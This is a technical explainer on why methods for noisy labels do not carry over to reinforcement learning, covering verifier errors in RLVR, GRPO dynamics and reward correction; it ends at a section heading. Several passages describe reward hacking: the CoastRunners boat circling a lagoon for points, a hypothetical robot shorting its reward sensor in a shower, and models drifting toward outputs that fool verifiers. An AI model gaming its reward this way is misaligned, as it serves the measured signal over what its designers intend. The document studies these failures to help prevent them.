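# Why methods for learning from noisy labels do not simply carry over to sequential decision-making

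## Wrong labels in a fixed dataset and wrong rewards for an acting agent

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples paired with answers, called labels, such as X-rays paired with diagnoses. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 training methods, reports that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong. These errors do harm because a large neural network has enough parameters to memorise them, so it can fit a training set perfectly whatever share of the labels is wrong and then do badly on new examples. Work on the problem goes back at least to 1988, when Angluin and Laird proposed a model in which every label flips with the same probability, below one half.

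In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. After each action it receives a number, the reward, instead of being shown the right action, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward. Rewards, like labels, can be wrong, for example when a sensor fails or a program that marks answers rejects a correct one. Remedies for wrong labels do not simply carry over to wrong rewards, because the agent's actions determine which situations it meets, and therefore which wrong rewards enter the data it learns from.

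### Random and systematic errors in labels

A dataset contains N examples, each with an input x, such as an image, and a true label y. The standard setup assumes that the pairs (x, y) are drawn independently from one fixed distribution D. The learner sees only x and a recorded label ỹ, which sometimes differs from y. It searches for a function f with a small average loss over the dataset, where the loss penalizes predictions that disagree with ỹ. But its users want a small average loss against the true labels, on new inputs from D.

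The simplest account of how ỹ comes to differ from y is a table of probabilities. With two labels, 0 and 1, it needs only two numbers, the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b:

| | recorded label 0 | recorded label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| true label 0 | 1 − a | a |
| true label 1 | b | 1 − b |

This is the noise transition matrix, or confusion matrix. With more classes, it has a row and a column for each. If all wrong classes are equally likely, the noise is symmetric. For example, with ten classes and an error rate of 18%, each of the nine wrong labels appears 2% of the time. Real confusions are usually uneven. In an example from Song and colleagues, annotators mistake a dog for a cat more often than for a fish.

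The table is a complete description only if the chance of an error depends on the true label alone, so that P(ỹ | x, y) = P(ỹ | y). The literature calls this class-conditional noise, and an error of this kind is a random error. Suppose a clerk who types up diagnoses hits the wrong key for one in fifty healthy patients and one in twenty sick ones. Then a = 0.02 and b = 0.05, and nothing in the X-ray makes a slip more or less likely. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) analyses this model and also requires that a + b < 1. At a + b = 1, a recorded label of 1 is equally likely whatever the true label is, so the labels carry no information. Above 1, a recorded label of 1 is more likely when the true label is 0.

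An error is systematic when its probability depends on the input as well as the true class. This is usually called instance-dependent noise. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, deliberately produced such errors by degrading images step by step and having a pool of classifiers label the results. As the contrast of one photograph drops, a dog's fur and snout disappear, leaving a silhouette that looks like a black cat. Speckles on a handwritten 5 close its gaps until it looks like an 8. A single table of error rates between classes cannot describe these errors, because a sharp picture of a dog and a washed-out one have different chances of being labeled a cat. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) uses "systematic" differently, for a steady confusion between two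 classes. Under the definition above, that confusion is random if it affects every member of the class equally often.

Human annotators make systematic errors. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with three workers to each image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time. Taking a majority vote lowered the error rate to 9%, and choosing a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one raised it to 40%. Workers confused trucks and automobiles 25 to 30% of the time, far more often than other classes, and a table of error rates between classes can express that pattern. To test whether such a table could express all the errors, Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into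 five clusters of similar images and estimated the table's row for that class separately in each cluster. If the errors depended only on the class, the five rows would have agreed up to chance. The rows differed, and a test against synthetic labels with the same average table gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. The ten repetitions behind that p-value reuse the same human labels, so its extreme smallness deserves little weight, but the differences between clusters are visible in the estimated rows themselves.

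When error rates vary with the input, the condition a + b < 1 has to hold at every input, as *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* states. The average rates can meet the condition even when it fails on some inputs. Suppose a and b are both 0.1 on nine tenths of the inputs and 0.9 on the remaining tenth. The average rates are 0.18 each and their sum is 0.36, well below 1, but nine in ten labels on that last tenth are reversed. A classifier that learns the reversed answers there gets about a tenth of its cases wrong, which may be tolerable. An agent could do much worse, because it could spend all its time among those inputs.

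### States, policies and regret

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action. The environment returns a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

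A policy also determines how often the agent visits each state, while a classifier has no comparable effect on its inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) writes d_π for the distribution of states that a policy π produces, averaged over the T steps of a run. This distribution changes when π changes. Data generated by the policy being trained are called on-policy data, and their distribution changes with every update.

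Ross and colleagues studied imitation learning, in which a classifier learns to copy an expert's actions. Their labels were all correct, but the changing distribution of states still causes trouble. If the classifier errs with probability p in the states the expert visits, the guarantee for T steps is p times T squared mistakes, rather than the roughly pT that an argument from fixed data would predict. The bound is larger because one mistake can take the classifier into states the expert never reached, where its error rate may be much higher than p. With p at 1% and T at 100, the fixed-data argument predicts one mistake, while the guarantee allows 100, one at every step. The worst case is lower for some problems. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for one sequence-prediction problem gives about 29 mistakes for the same p and T.

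Rewards can be wrong too. The true reward, r, is the one the designers want scored, and the observed reward, r̃, is the one the agent receives. Both are 0 or 1 unless stated otherwise. Regret is how much less true reward a policy collects than the best policy would over the same number of steps, regardless of how much observed reward it collects.

Rewards can have random errors just as labels can. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) study agents that observe a true reward of 0 as 1 with probability *a*, and a true reward of 1 as 0 with probability *b*. These probabilities are the same in every state, so the agent faces the same error rates wherever it goes.

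### The corrupt reward MDP

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, dropped that restriction. Their corrupt reward MDP is an ordinary MDP, with finitely many states, actions and reward levels between 0 and 1, together with a corruption function C. The function takes a state s and the true reward there, and returns the observed reward:

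r̃(s) = C_s(r(s))

C_s leaves the reward unchanged in a healthy state but can return any reward in a corrupt one. The transition probabilities, the true reward function and the corruption function are fixed, and the agent typically knows none of them.

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward. In the shower state, C_s turns every true reward into 1. To illustrate the regret with invented numbers, suppose the best policy is to clean the house, which earns a true reward of 1 on 60 of every 100 steps. A robot that stays in the shower for 100 steps has an observed return of 100, a true return of 0 and a regret of 60.

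The other example is a real one. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its score averaged 20 percent higher than human players' scores. The score counter worked properly, but the designers had chosen the wrong thing to count. Everitt and colleagues treat this as corruption, just as they treat a short circuit, because the observed reward r̃ is high on the loop while the true reward r is 0.

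In both examples the error is the same on every visit, so more time in the shower gives the robot a more precise estimate of the wrong reward. Errors drawn at random on each visit would average out. The errors are also large, so assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true one would not help. Some assumption about C is necessary, because Everitt and colleagues proved that without one no agent can get its worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible policy.

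### Language models and automatic checkers

Much of the recent work on wrong rewards concerns language models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to the training recipe for Tülu 3 and credits DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. In RLVR, a language model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes a response. An automatic checker, called the verifier, compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs a program against tests, and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. In the terms above, the prompt is the state, the whole response can be treated as the action, and the language model is the policy.

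The usual training algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. For every prompt the model writes a group of G responses, and response i receives the advantage

A_i = (r̃_i − mean(r̃_1, …, r̃_G)) / (std(r̃_1, …, r̃_G) + δ)

where std is the standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the group's own average, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains. Since a response competes only with others to the same prompt, practitioners often sample far more responses per prompt than with other methods, according to the textbook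 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

If two of the eight responses in a group are correct and the verifier makes no mistake, the mean reward is 0.25, the correct responses each get an advantage of about 1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the six, that response's advantage rises from −0.58 to 1.29. The error also lowers the advantage of each correct response from 1.73 to 1.29. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training.

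*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* uses a reward of 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. An error can therefore come from the reference answer or from the equivalence test, and these two kinds of error behave differently.

Suppose the correct answer is 12 but the answer key has 21. Even a verifier that compares answers perfectly will give every response of 12 a reward of 0 and every response of 21 a reward of 1. In classification, a wrong label always enters the loss. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that in RLVR its effect depends on what the model writes. If the model never answers 21, all its responses to that prompt score 0, and the prompt is wasted. If it sometimes answers 21, training reinforces the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues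 separate the two cases by whether the probability of the wrong answer is exactly zero, but a language model almost never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the effect depends on whether 21 appears among the sampled responses. If each response has a 1% chance of being 21, it appears in about 8% of groups of eight.

A faulty verifier can make mistakes even when the reference answer is right. For example, a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites mathematically identical to the reference. The audit also found the opposite fault in a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. Tests for computer programs tend to miss errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite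 Is Leaky*, examines MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, and stresses that a wrong program that passes such tests passes them on every attempt.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between random and systematic errors to verifiers. Random errors are independent of the prompt and the response given the true reward, while systematic errors depend on them, for instance on a keyword in the response. The rates a and b stay constant throughout training when errors are random, but they can drift when errors are systematic, because the model may learn to produce or avoid whatever triggers the errors.

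### Four assumptions behind the guarantees for fixed data

Together, theorems about learning from noisy labels rely on the four assumptions below, though a given theorem may not need all of them. An acting agent can violate each one.

1. The inputs come from a distribution that the learner does not influence. An agent's policy decides which states it visits, so every update changes the distribution of the next batch of data.
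2. Given the true label, errors are independent of the input. If a sensor or verifier fails only in certain states or on certain responses, training can steer the agent towards them.
3. The measure of performance uses the same distribution of inputs as the training data. An agent's performance depends on the states that its final policy visits, and the earlier data may hardly contain them.
4. Wrong labels are a limited share of the data, a quantity known as the contamination share when an adversary picks which labels to alter. One corrupt state can supply nearly all of an agent's data once the policy settles there.

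These assumptions can fail separately. The errors in the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected depend on the image, but no classifier changed which images were in the collection. Wang and colleagues study agents whose rewards have the same error rates in every state, but the states the agents visit shift as they learn. RLVR is a mixed case because the prompts normally come from a fixed list that the model does not influence, while the model generates the responses, where many verifier errors occur.

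The share of wrong rewards can change even when the errors are random. Suppose a verifier never accepts a wrong answer but rejects one correct answer in five (a = 0, b = 0.2). When the model answers 10% of problems correctly, 2% of its rewards are wrong. When it answers 90% correctly, 18% of its rewards are wrong, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

Systematic errors let the share of wrong rewards vary much more. Everitt and colleagues consider environments in which at most a fixed number of states are corrupt, but the share of corrupt rewards an agent receives still depends on how often it visits those states. If the shower is one of a thousand states, a robot that visits them all equally gets 0.1% of its rewards from the faulty sensor, while one that has learned to stay in the shower gets all of them from it.

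## Checking whether the errors are random or depend on what the agent does

Random errors usually leave the ranking of policies intact, so they do much less damage than the faulty sensor in the shower. Anyone training an agent on unreliable rewards should therefore first check whether the errors are random.

### Why random errors preserve the ranking

By the definitions of a and b, the observed reward averages a when the true reward is 0 and 1 − b when it is 1. One formula covers both cases:

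E[r̃ | r] = a + (1 − a − b) r

On average, then, the observed reward is the true reward shrunk by the factor 1 − a − b and raised by a. Summed over an episode (one run of the task) of T steps, the expected observed return is

aT + (1 − a − b) × (expected true return)

If every episode has the same length, aT is the same for all policies. A policy with a higher true return then also has a higher observed return, as long as a + b is below 1. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, two policies that earn a true reward on 30% and 60% of their steps have average observed rewards of 0.41 and 0.62 per step. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, but the better policy still ranks higher. At a + b = 1 all policies look equally good, and above 1 the order reverses. Discounting doesn't change this, because the bonus becomes a(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)), which is also the same for every policy.

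The formula holds in each state separately, so it holds for any mixture of states. The ranking therefore stays the same even when an agent changes which states it visits as it learns, which breaks the assumption of a fixed input distribution. The ranking would not be preserved if a varied between states. With a = 0.3 in one room and 0.05 elsewhere, an agent doing nothing useful would gain 0.25 observed reward per step just by moving to that room.

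The argument also requires that rewards have only two levels. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) points out that with more levels, a table of error probabilities can describe noise that changes which policy is optimal. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and the only error is that a 2 is recorded as 0 in 40% of cases, so its observed average is 1.2. A policy that always earns 1 has an observed average of 1. A policy that earns 2 on 60% of its steps and 0 on the rest has a better true average, 1.2, but an observed average of only 0.72. Training on the observed rewards would favor the worse policy, even though the three levels are still in the right order on average.

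### Episodes of different lengths

The bonus aT can do harm when the agent can influence T. Keep a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, with no discounting, and suppose the task ends when the agent reaches a goal. An agent that finishes in one step with a true reward of 1 has an expected observed reward of 0.9. An agent that wanders for ten steps with a true reward of 0 at each has an expected total of 10 × 0.2 = 2.0. Even five steps of wandering yield 1.0, which is more than finishing does. The agent therefore learns to avoid the goal, even though the errors are perfectly random and a + b is only 0.3.

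Discounting helps only if it is heavy. Endless wandering is worth a/(1 − γ), so finishing at once is worth more only if γ is below about 0.78. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, wandering is worth 20. *Reasoning without Regret* (2025) gives the general condition for reaching a goal to be worth more than looping: the reward per step must be less than 1 − γ times the value of the goal, minus a tolerance.

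Designers can remove the incentive by making all episodes equally long. If the agent that finishes early keeps receiving noisy zeros for the other nine steps, its expected total reward is 0.9 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.7, and wandering again earns less. The reward correction that Wang and colleagues use when the error rates are known also removes the bonus.

RLVR normally avoids the problem because each response gets a single reward, however long it is. Training with process reward models, which score each reasoning step, is more prone to it. In the method that *Stop Summation* (2025) describes, the comparison within a group can penalize a response with more steps more heavily than a shorter one with the same total reward, so the number of steps affects training even without random errors.

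### The threshold at a + b = 1

Even when errors preserve the ranking of policies, training may not find the best one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, ICML, 2026) analyzes how GRPO behaves over time when its verifier makes random errors.

They consider one prompt at a time and group the possible responses into modes, which are recurring ways of solving the problem or getting it wrong. Let p be the total probability of the incorrect modes, and let J = 1 − a − b, known in medical testing as Youden's index. The verifier accepts a response with probability q = (1 − b) − Jp. In a large group, the mean reward is close to q and the standard deviation is close to σ = √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ. Subtracting the mean removes the bonus a, since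 all responses in the group share it.

Next they describe training with replicator dynamics, equations from evolutionary game theory in which a type becomes more common if its fitness is above the population's average. Here the types are modes and fitness is the average advantage. With one correct and one incorrect mode, the result is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. At J = 0 there is no systematic movement, and below 0 wrong answers take over. With several modes the threshold stays where it is, although the correct modes also compete with each other until one dominates. A model that never produces a correct answer (p = 1) cannot start learning at any J.

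Above the threshold, noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point. The slowdown can still be severe, and it gets worse as the model improves. With a perfect verifier, σ shrinks as mistakes become rare, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining signal. False negatives keep σ large, which limits this magnification. For a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the equation implies that cutting wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 1.5 times as long as with a perfect verifier. Going from 10% to 1% takes 3 times as long, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes 9 times as long.

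However, noise does change where learning ends when a training run includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. As wrong answers become rare, the effect of the reward shrinks faster than the effect of the penalty, so the two balance before p reaches 0. Rad and colleagues show that this balance point depends on J.

To test the threshold, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python tasks, with two passes over the data and no KL penalty. They flipped the training rewards at random, scored the model with the unaltered tests, and averaged the results over five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation tasks.

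| a | b | J | tasks solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction in every row. The runs with positive J did not reach a common end point, though two passes may have been too few. A second experiment, which used PPO, a 7-billion-parameter model and a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K, better supports a common end point. Its runs with positive J all rose from about 24% to 63–64%, while the run near J = 0 stayed at 21–22% and the one with negative J fell to 1–3%.

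### Experiments with randomly flipped rewards

The best-known result of this kind predates the theory. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty, and flipped the rewards of all four responses for a chosen share of the questions. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

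This is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Lv and colleagues also rewarded the model just for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking answers, and it peaked at 70.21%. Evidently this model can gain most of those points from a reward that carries little information about correctness. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. The theory also does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate, where J is still 0.4 and learning should only be slower.

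In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to generate code on 374 MBPP problems. The reward was the share of unit tests passed, and they redrew which results to flip each time a problem came up. When they flipped the results for a whole group of responses at once, the average score in two late evaluations stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free 0.890 at flip rates up to 20%. The loss was 2.0 points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

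The same error rate did more harm when rewards were flipped separately for each response than when they were flipped for whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 0.863 with separate flips and 0.883 with whole-group flips, against 0.884 without noise. The separate-flip figure rests on only two runs, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage exactly, so on average a group still contributes 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 of its clean signal, and nine groups in ten are unaffected. Separate flips at 10% put at least one wrong reward into 57% of groups of eight. They can also create a signal where there should be none. If all eight responses are wrong, each gets an advantage of 0 under a perfect verifier or a whole-group flip, but a single false positive gives one wrong response an advantage of 2.65.

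Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite. They expected separate flips only to make rewards sparser, with little effect on the final result, so they flipped whole questions instead. Their figures may therefore understate how much harm separate flips would do.

Separate flips do not always do much harm, however. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, flipped individual verdicts while training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on GSM8K. Clean training raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs kept 91% and 106% of that gain. In a separate comparison after 60 steps, runs with 30% flips had kept 61% and 83%. If progress shrank in proportion to J, runs would be expected to keep only 80% of the gain with 10% flips and 40% with 30% flips.

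Hou attributes this to GRPO's normalisation, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. But flips rescale only the average reward, and individual rewards remain 0 or 1. With half the responses correct and a = b = 0.1, the standard deviation stays at 0.5, and the difference in average advantage between correct and wrong responses falls from 2 to 1.6. Normalisation alone therefore cannot restore the lost signal. Hou also points to the Adam optimiser, which converts gradients into changes to the model. This is more convincing, because Adam adjusts for the gradients' overall size and can make up some of the difference.

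### Whether more computation closes the gap

An earlier version of *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that, at any positive J, more responses per prompt or more training steps will get the model to the same end point faster. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested the prediction about responses in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026), an ICML workshop paper. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, varied a and b separately from 0 to 0.5, and sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt. More responses helped at every noise level, but the models still did worse than those trained without noise. They conclude that computation cannot replace a good verifier.

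Several features of the design weaken that conclusion. Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran each setting once, for a single pass through the data, with a KL penalty of 0.01. Rad and colleagues expect a lasting gap under such a penalty. The formula fitted to the results has one term for the number of responses, separate terms for the error rates, and no interaction between them, so it gives the same gap at 8 and 32 responses regardless of the data. In an additional experiment with a = b, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with 64 responses and 30% flips than with 4 responses and a perfect verifier. Sixteen times as many responses made up for the noise there, though a clean run with 64 responses would be a fairer comparison.

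The two papers also differ on which errors do more harm. Rad and colleagues found false positives worse at J = 0.3, as the table shows, while Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives worse and a moderate rate of false positives even helpful. The fitted formula is a poor basis for the second finding, since for the larger model it also predicts a gain of about 8 points from 30% false negatives alone. For the smaller model, it predicts a loss of 6 points from 30% false positives and 2 points from 30% false negatives.

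The replicator equation could reconcile them. At J = 0.3 with 87% of responses wrong, roughly where the coding model started, the advantage of correct over incorrect responses is 1.55 if all errors are false negatives and 0.68 if all are false positives. With 13% of responses wrong, the two numbers swap. False positives should therefore do more harm while a model is weak, and false negatives once it is strong. The existing experiments are too noisy to confirm this.

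The results on the main question conflict less than the papers' conclusions do. The theory concerns training without a KL penalty that can go on indefinitely, but real runs stop. Because the last improvements come slowly, a run with noisy rewards will usually end somewhat lower even where the theory is right. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar view of an experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues, in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That experiment used a fixed budget and a KL penalty, and left out clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update. For a capable model, error rates of 10% to 20% seem tolerable if the errors are random. These experiments don't establish a safe general limit, however, since Llama collapsed at 30%.

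### Measuring error rates in separate groups

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the errors were random because they had introduced them at random. Random flips are a poor guide to verifiers whose mistakes follow a pattern, or to answer keys with real annotation errors, so a practitioner has to check which kind of error they have.

The practitioner takes a sample of the agent's own outputs and gets a more trustworthy judgement of each, from a person or a more thorough test. They then sort the outputs into groups and compute a and b separately for each group. If the errors are random, the rates should agree across groups, apart from chance variation. Wei and colleagues ran this kind of test on human labels. The overall share of wrong rewards cannot replace this comparison, because it also depends on the agent's accuracy.

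The most important groups are those the agent can move between, such as regions of the state space, answer formats, lengths or languages. Differences between prompts matter less in RLVR, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt and the model does not choose its prompts. If the error rates a and b depend only on the prompt and sum to less than 1 for every prompt, correct responses keep their advantage on all of them, though the model learns more slowly from some.

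Strictly speaking, a verifier that always gives the same output the same verdict never makes random errors, because it misjudges each output either always or never. Zhang found a strong pattern in such errors, using an audit before training that took little compute. For every programming task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the standard tests but failed a larger set. During training, the share of false positives was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks with flagged programs than on the others, a difference that a single average over all tasks would not have shown.

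Small samples can also hide errors that depend on what the agent does. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 5% in one group and 15% in another, a practitioner needs about 140 wrong outputs from each group. Detecting a similar difference in false-negative rates takes about as many correct outputs. It helps to sample rare groups more heavily, because training can make them common. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers in the usual format and 60% in an unusual one. If 5% of wrong answers use the unusual format, the average false-positive rate is 4.9%, which looks harmless. If training raises that share to 80%, the average rises to 48.4%.

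For the same reason, one measurement before training is not enough. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. This means a was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the stronger one, where any false-negative rate above 17% would make J negative. The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest. Those figures come from comparing models of different strength, not from following one through training, but an agent that improves could cause the same shift. Repeating the check on a later policy, with the same groups plus any new kinds of output, would reveal such a shift.

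## Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

If the errors are random and a practitioner knows the rates a and b, they can remove the effect of the noise on the average reward. Loss correction, a technique from classification, does this by changing the loss or the reward so that its average over the random errors equals its value on clean data. The proof also holds for an acting agent. However, the normalisation in GRPO cancels the simplest form of the correction, and a single state with a faulty sensor can make the corrected reward misleading.

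### Backward and forward correction in classification

Natarajan and colleagues worked out the two-label case in 2013. For a given prediction, let L₁ be the loss if the label is 1 and L₀ the loss if the label is 0. Ordinary training uses L₁ whenever the recorded label is 1. The corrected loss allows for the chance that the label is wrong:

- recorded label 1: [(1 − a)L₁ − bL₀] / (1 − a − b)
- recorded label 0: [(1 − b)L₀ − aL₁] / (1 − a − b)

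If an input's true label is 1, its recorded label is 1 with probability 1 − b and 0 with probability b. When we average the two lines with those weights, the L₀ terms cancel and L₁ keeps the coefficient [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] / (1 − a − b), which equals 1. The average is therefore L₁, the loss on the clean label. The same steps give L₀ when the true label is 0.

Suppose a = 0.2, b = 0.1, and a classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.9. With the usual logarithmic loss, L₁ is 0.105 and L₀ is 2.303. The corrected loss is −0.209 if the recorded label is 1 and 2.930 if it is 0. For an input whose true label is 1, these average to 0.9 × (−0.209) + 0.1 × 2.930 = 0.105, which equals L₁. Individual corrected losses can be negative, and they vary more than the clean loss.

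Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes and applied it to neural networks. They put the losses for all possible labels in a column ℓ and multiply it by the inverse of the noise transition matrix, T⁻¹. Averaging over the recorded labels multiplies the result by T, and since T T⁻¹ℓ = ℓ, this recovers the losses for the true labels. They call this backward correction because it goes one step back through the process that produced the noise. T must be invertible. If it is close to non-invertible, the entries of T⁻¹ become very large, and Patrini and colleagues suggest first mixing T with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming less noise.

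Their other method, forward correction, changes the predictions instead. The network predicts the true label, the matrix converts this into a prediction of the recorded label, and the loss compares that with the label in the dataset. With two labels, if the network predicts that the true label is 1 with probability p, the converted prediction is that the recorded label is 1 with probability a + (1 − a − b)p. In the example above, 0.9 becomes 0.83. If the true label is actually 1 with probability q, the recorded label is 1 with probability a + (1 − a − b)q. Logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted and actual probabilities for the recorded label are equal, which happens at p = q.

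Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction, which gives the right average loss for every classifier. Forward correction only ensures that the best classifier is the same as on clean data, and only if the network is flexible enough to represent it. It still did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and text, which they attribute to its not needing matrix inversion.

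Both proofs treat each input separately, so neither depends on how often each input occurs. They therefore still hold when an agent changes which states it visits. But both use a single matrix for all inputs, so they require the errors to depend only on the true label.

### Corrected rewards

Wang and colleagues applied backward correction to rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, their surrogate reward is

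r̂ = (r̃ − a) / (1 − a − b)

The observed reward averages a + (1 − a − b)r when the true reward is r. Subtracting a from the observed reward and dividing by 1 − a − b gives a corrected reward that averages r, so it is unbiased. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an observed 1 becomes 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and an observed 0 becomes −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. The corrected reward then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 when the true reward is 1, and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 when the true reward is 0.

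This removes the incentive to wander in tasks that end at a goal. On average, ten useless steps now earn 0 instead of 2, and finishing at once earns 1 instead of 0.9.

For more than two reward levels, Wang and colleagues list the levels in a column R and compute the corrected values as R̂ = C⁻¹R. Here C is the noise transition matrix, not the corruption function that Everitt and colleagues denote by the same letter. Consider again rewards of 0, 1 and 2, where the only error is that 40% of the 2s appear as 0. The matrix and its solution are

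C = [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0.4, 0, 0.6], R̂ = (0, 1, 3.33)

An observed 2 now counts as 3.33, which makes up for the missing 2s. A policy that earns 2 on 60% of its steps and 0 on the rest averages 0.6 × 0.6 × 3.33 = 1.2, while a policy that always earns 1 averages 1, so the better policy ranks first again. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each as a level. Finer intervals are more precise but require a larger matrix.

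Their convergence theorem concerns Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry Q(s, u) for each state s and action u. The entry estimates the discounted return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, which leads to some state s′, the algorithm updates the entry:

Q(s, u) ← (1 − α) Q(s, u) + α [r̂ + γ max Q(s′, u′)]

The maximum is over the actions u′ available in s′, and α is a step size. Wang and colleagues prove that the table converges with probability 1 to the optimal values for the true reward if the step sizes at every entry add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The agent must therefore keep trying every action in every state, but it may visit states in any proportions, and these may change during training. The table converges to the right values because the corrected reward equals the true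 reward plus an error that averages zero, and the shrinking steps average the error out.

### The cost in samples

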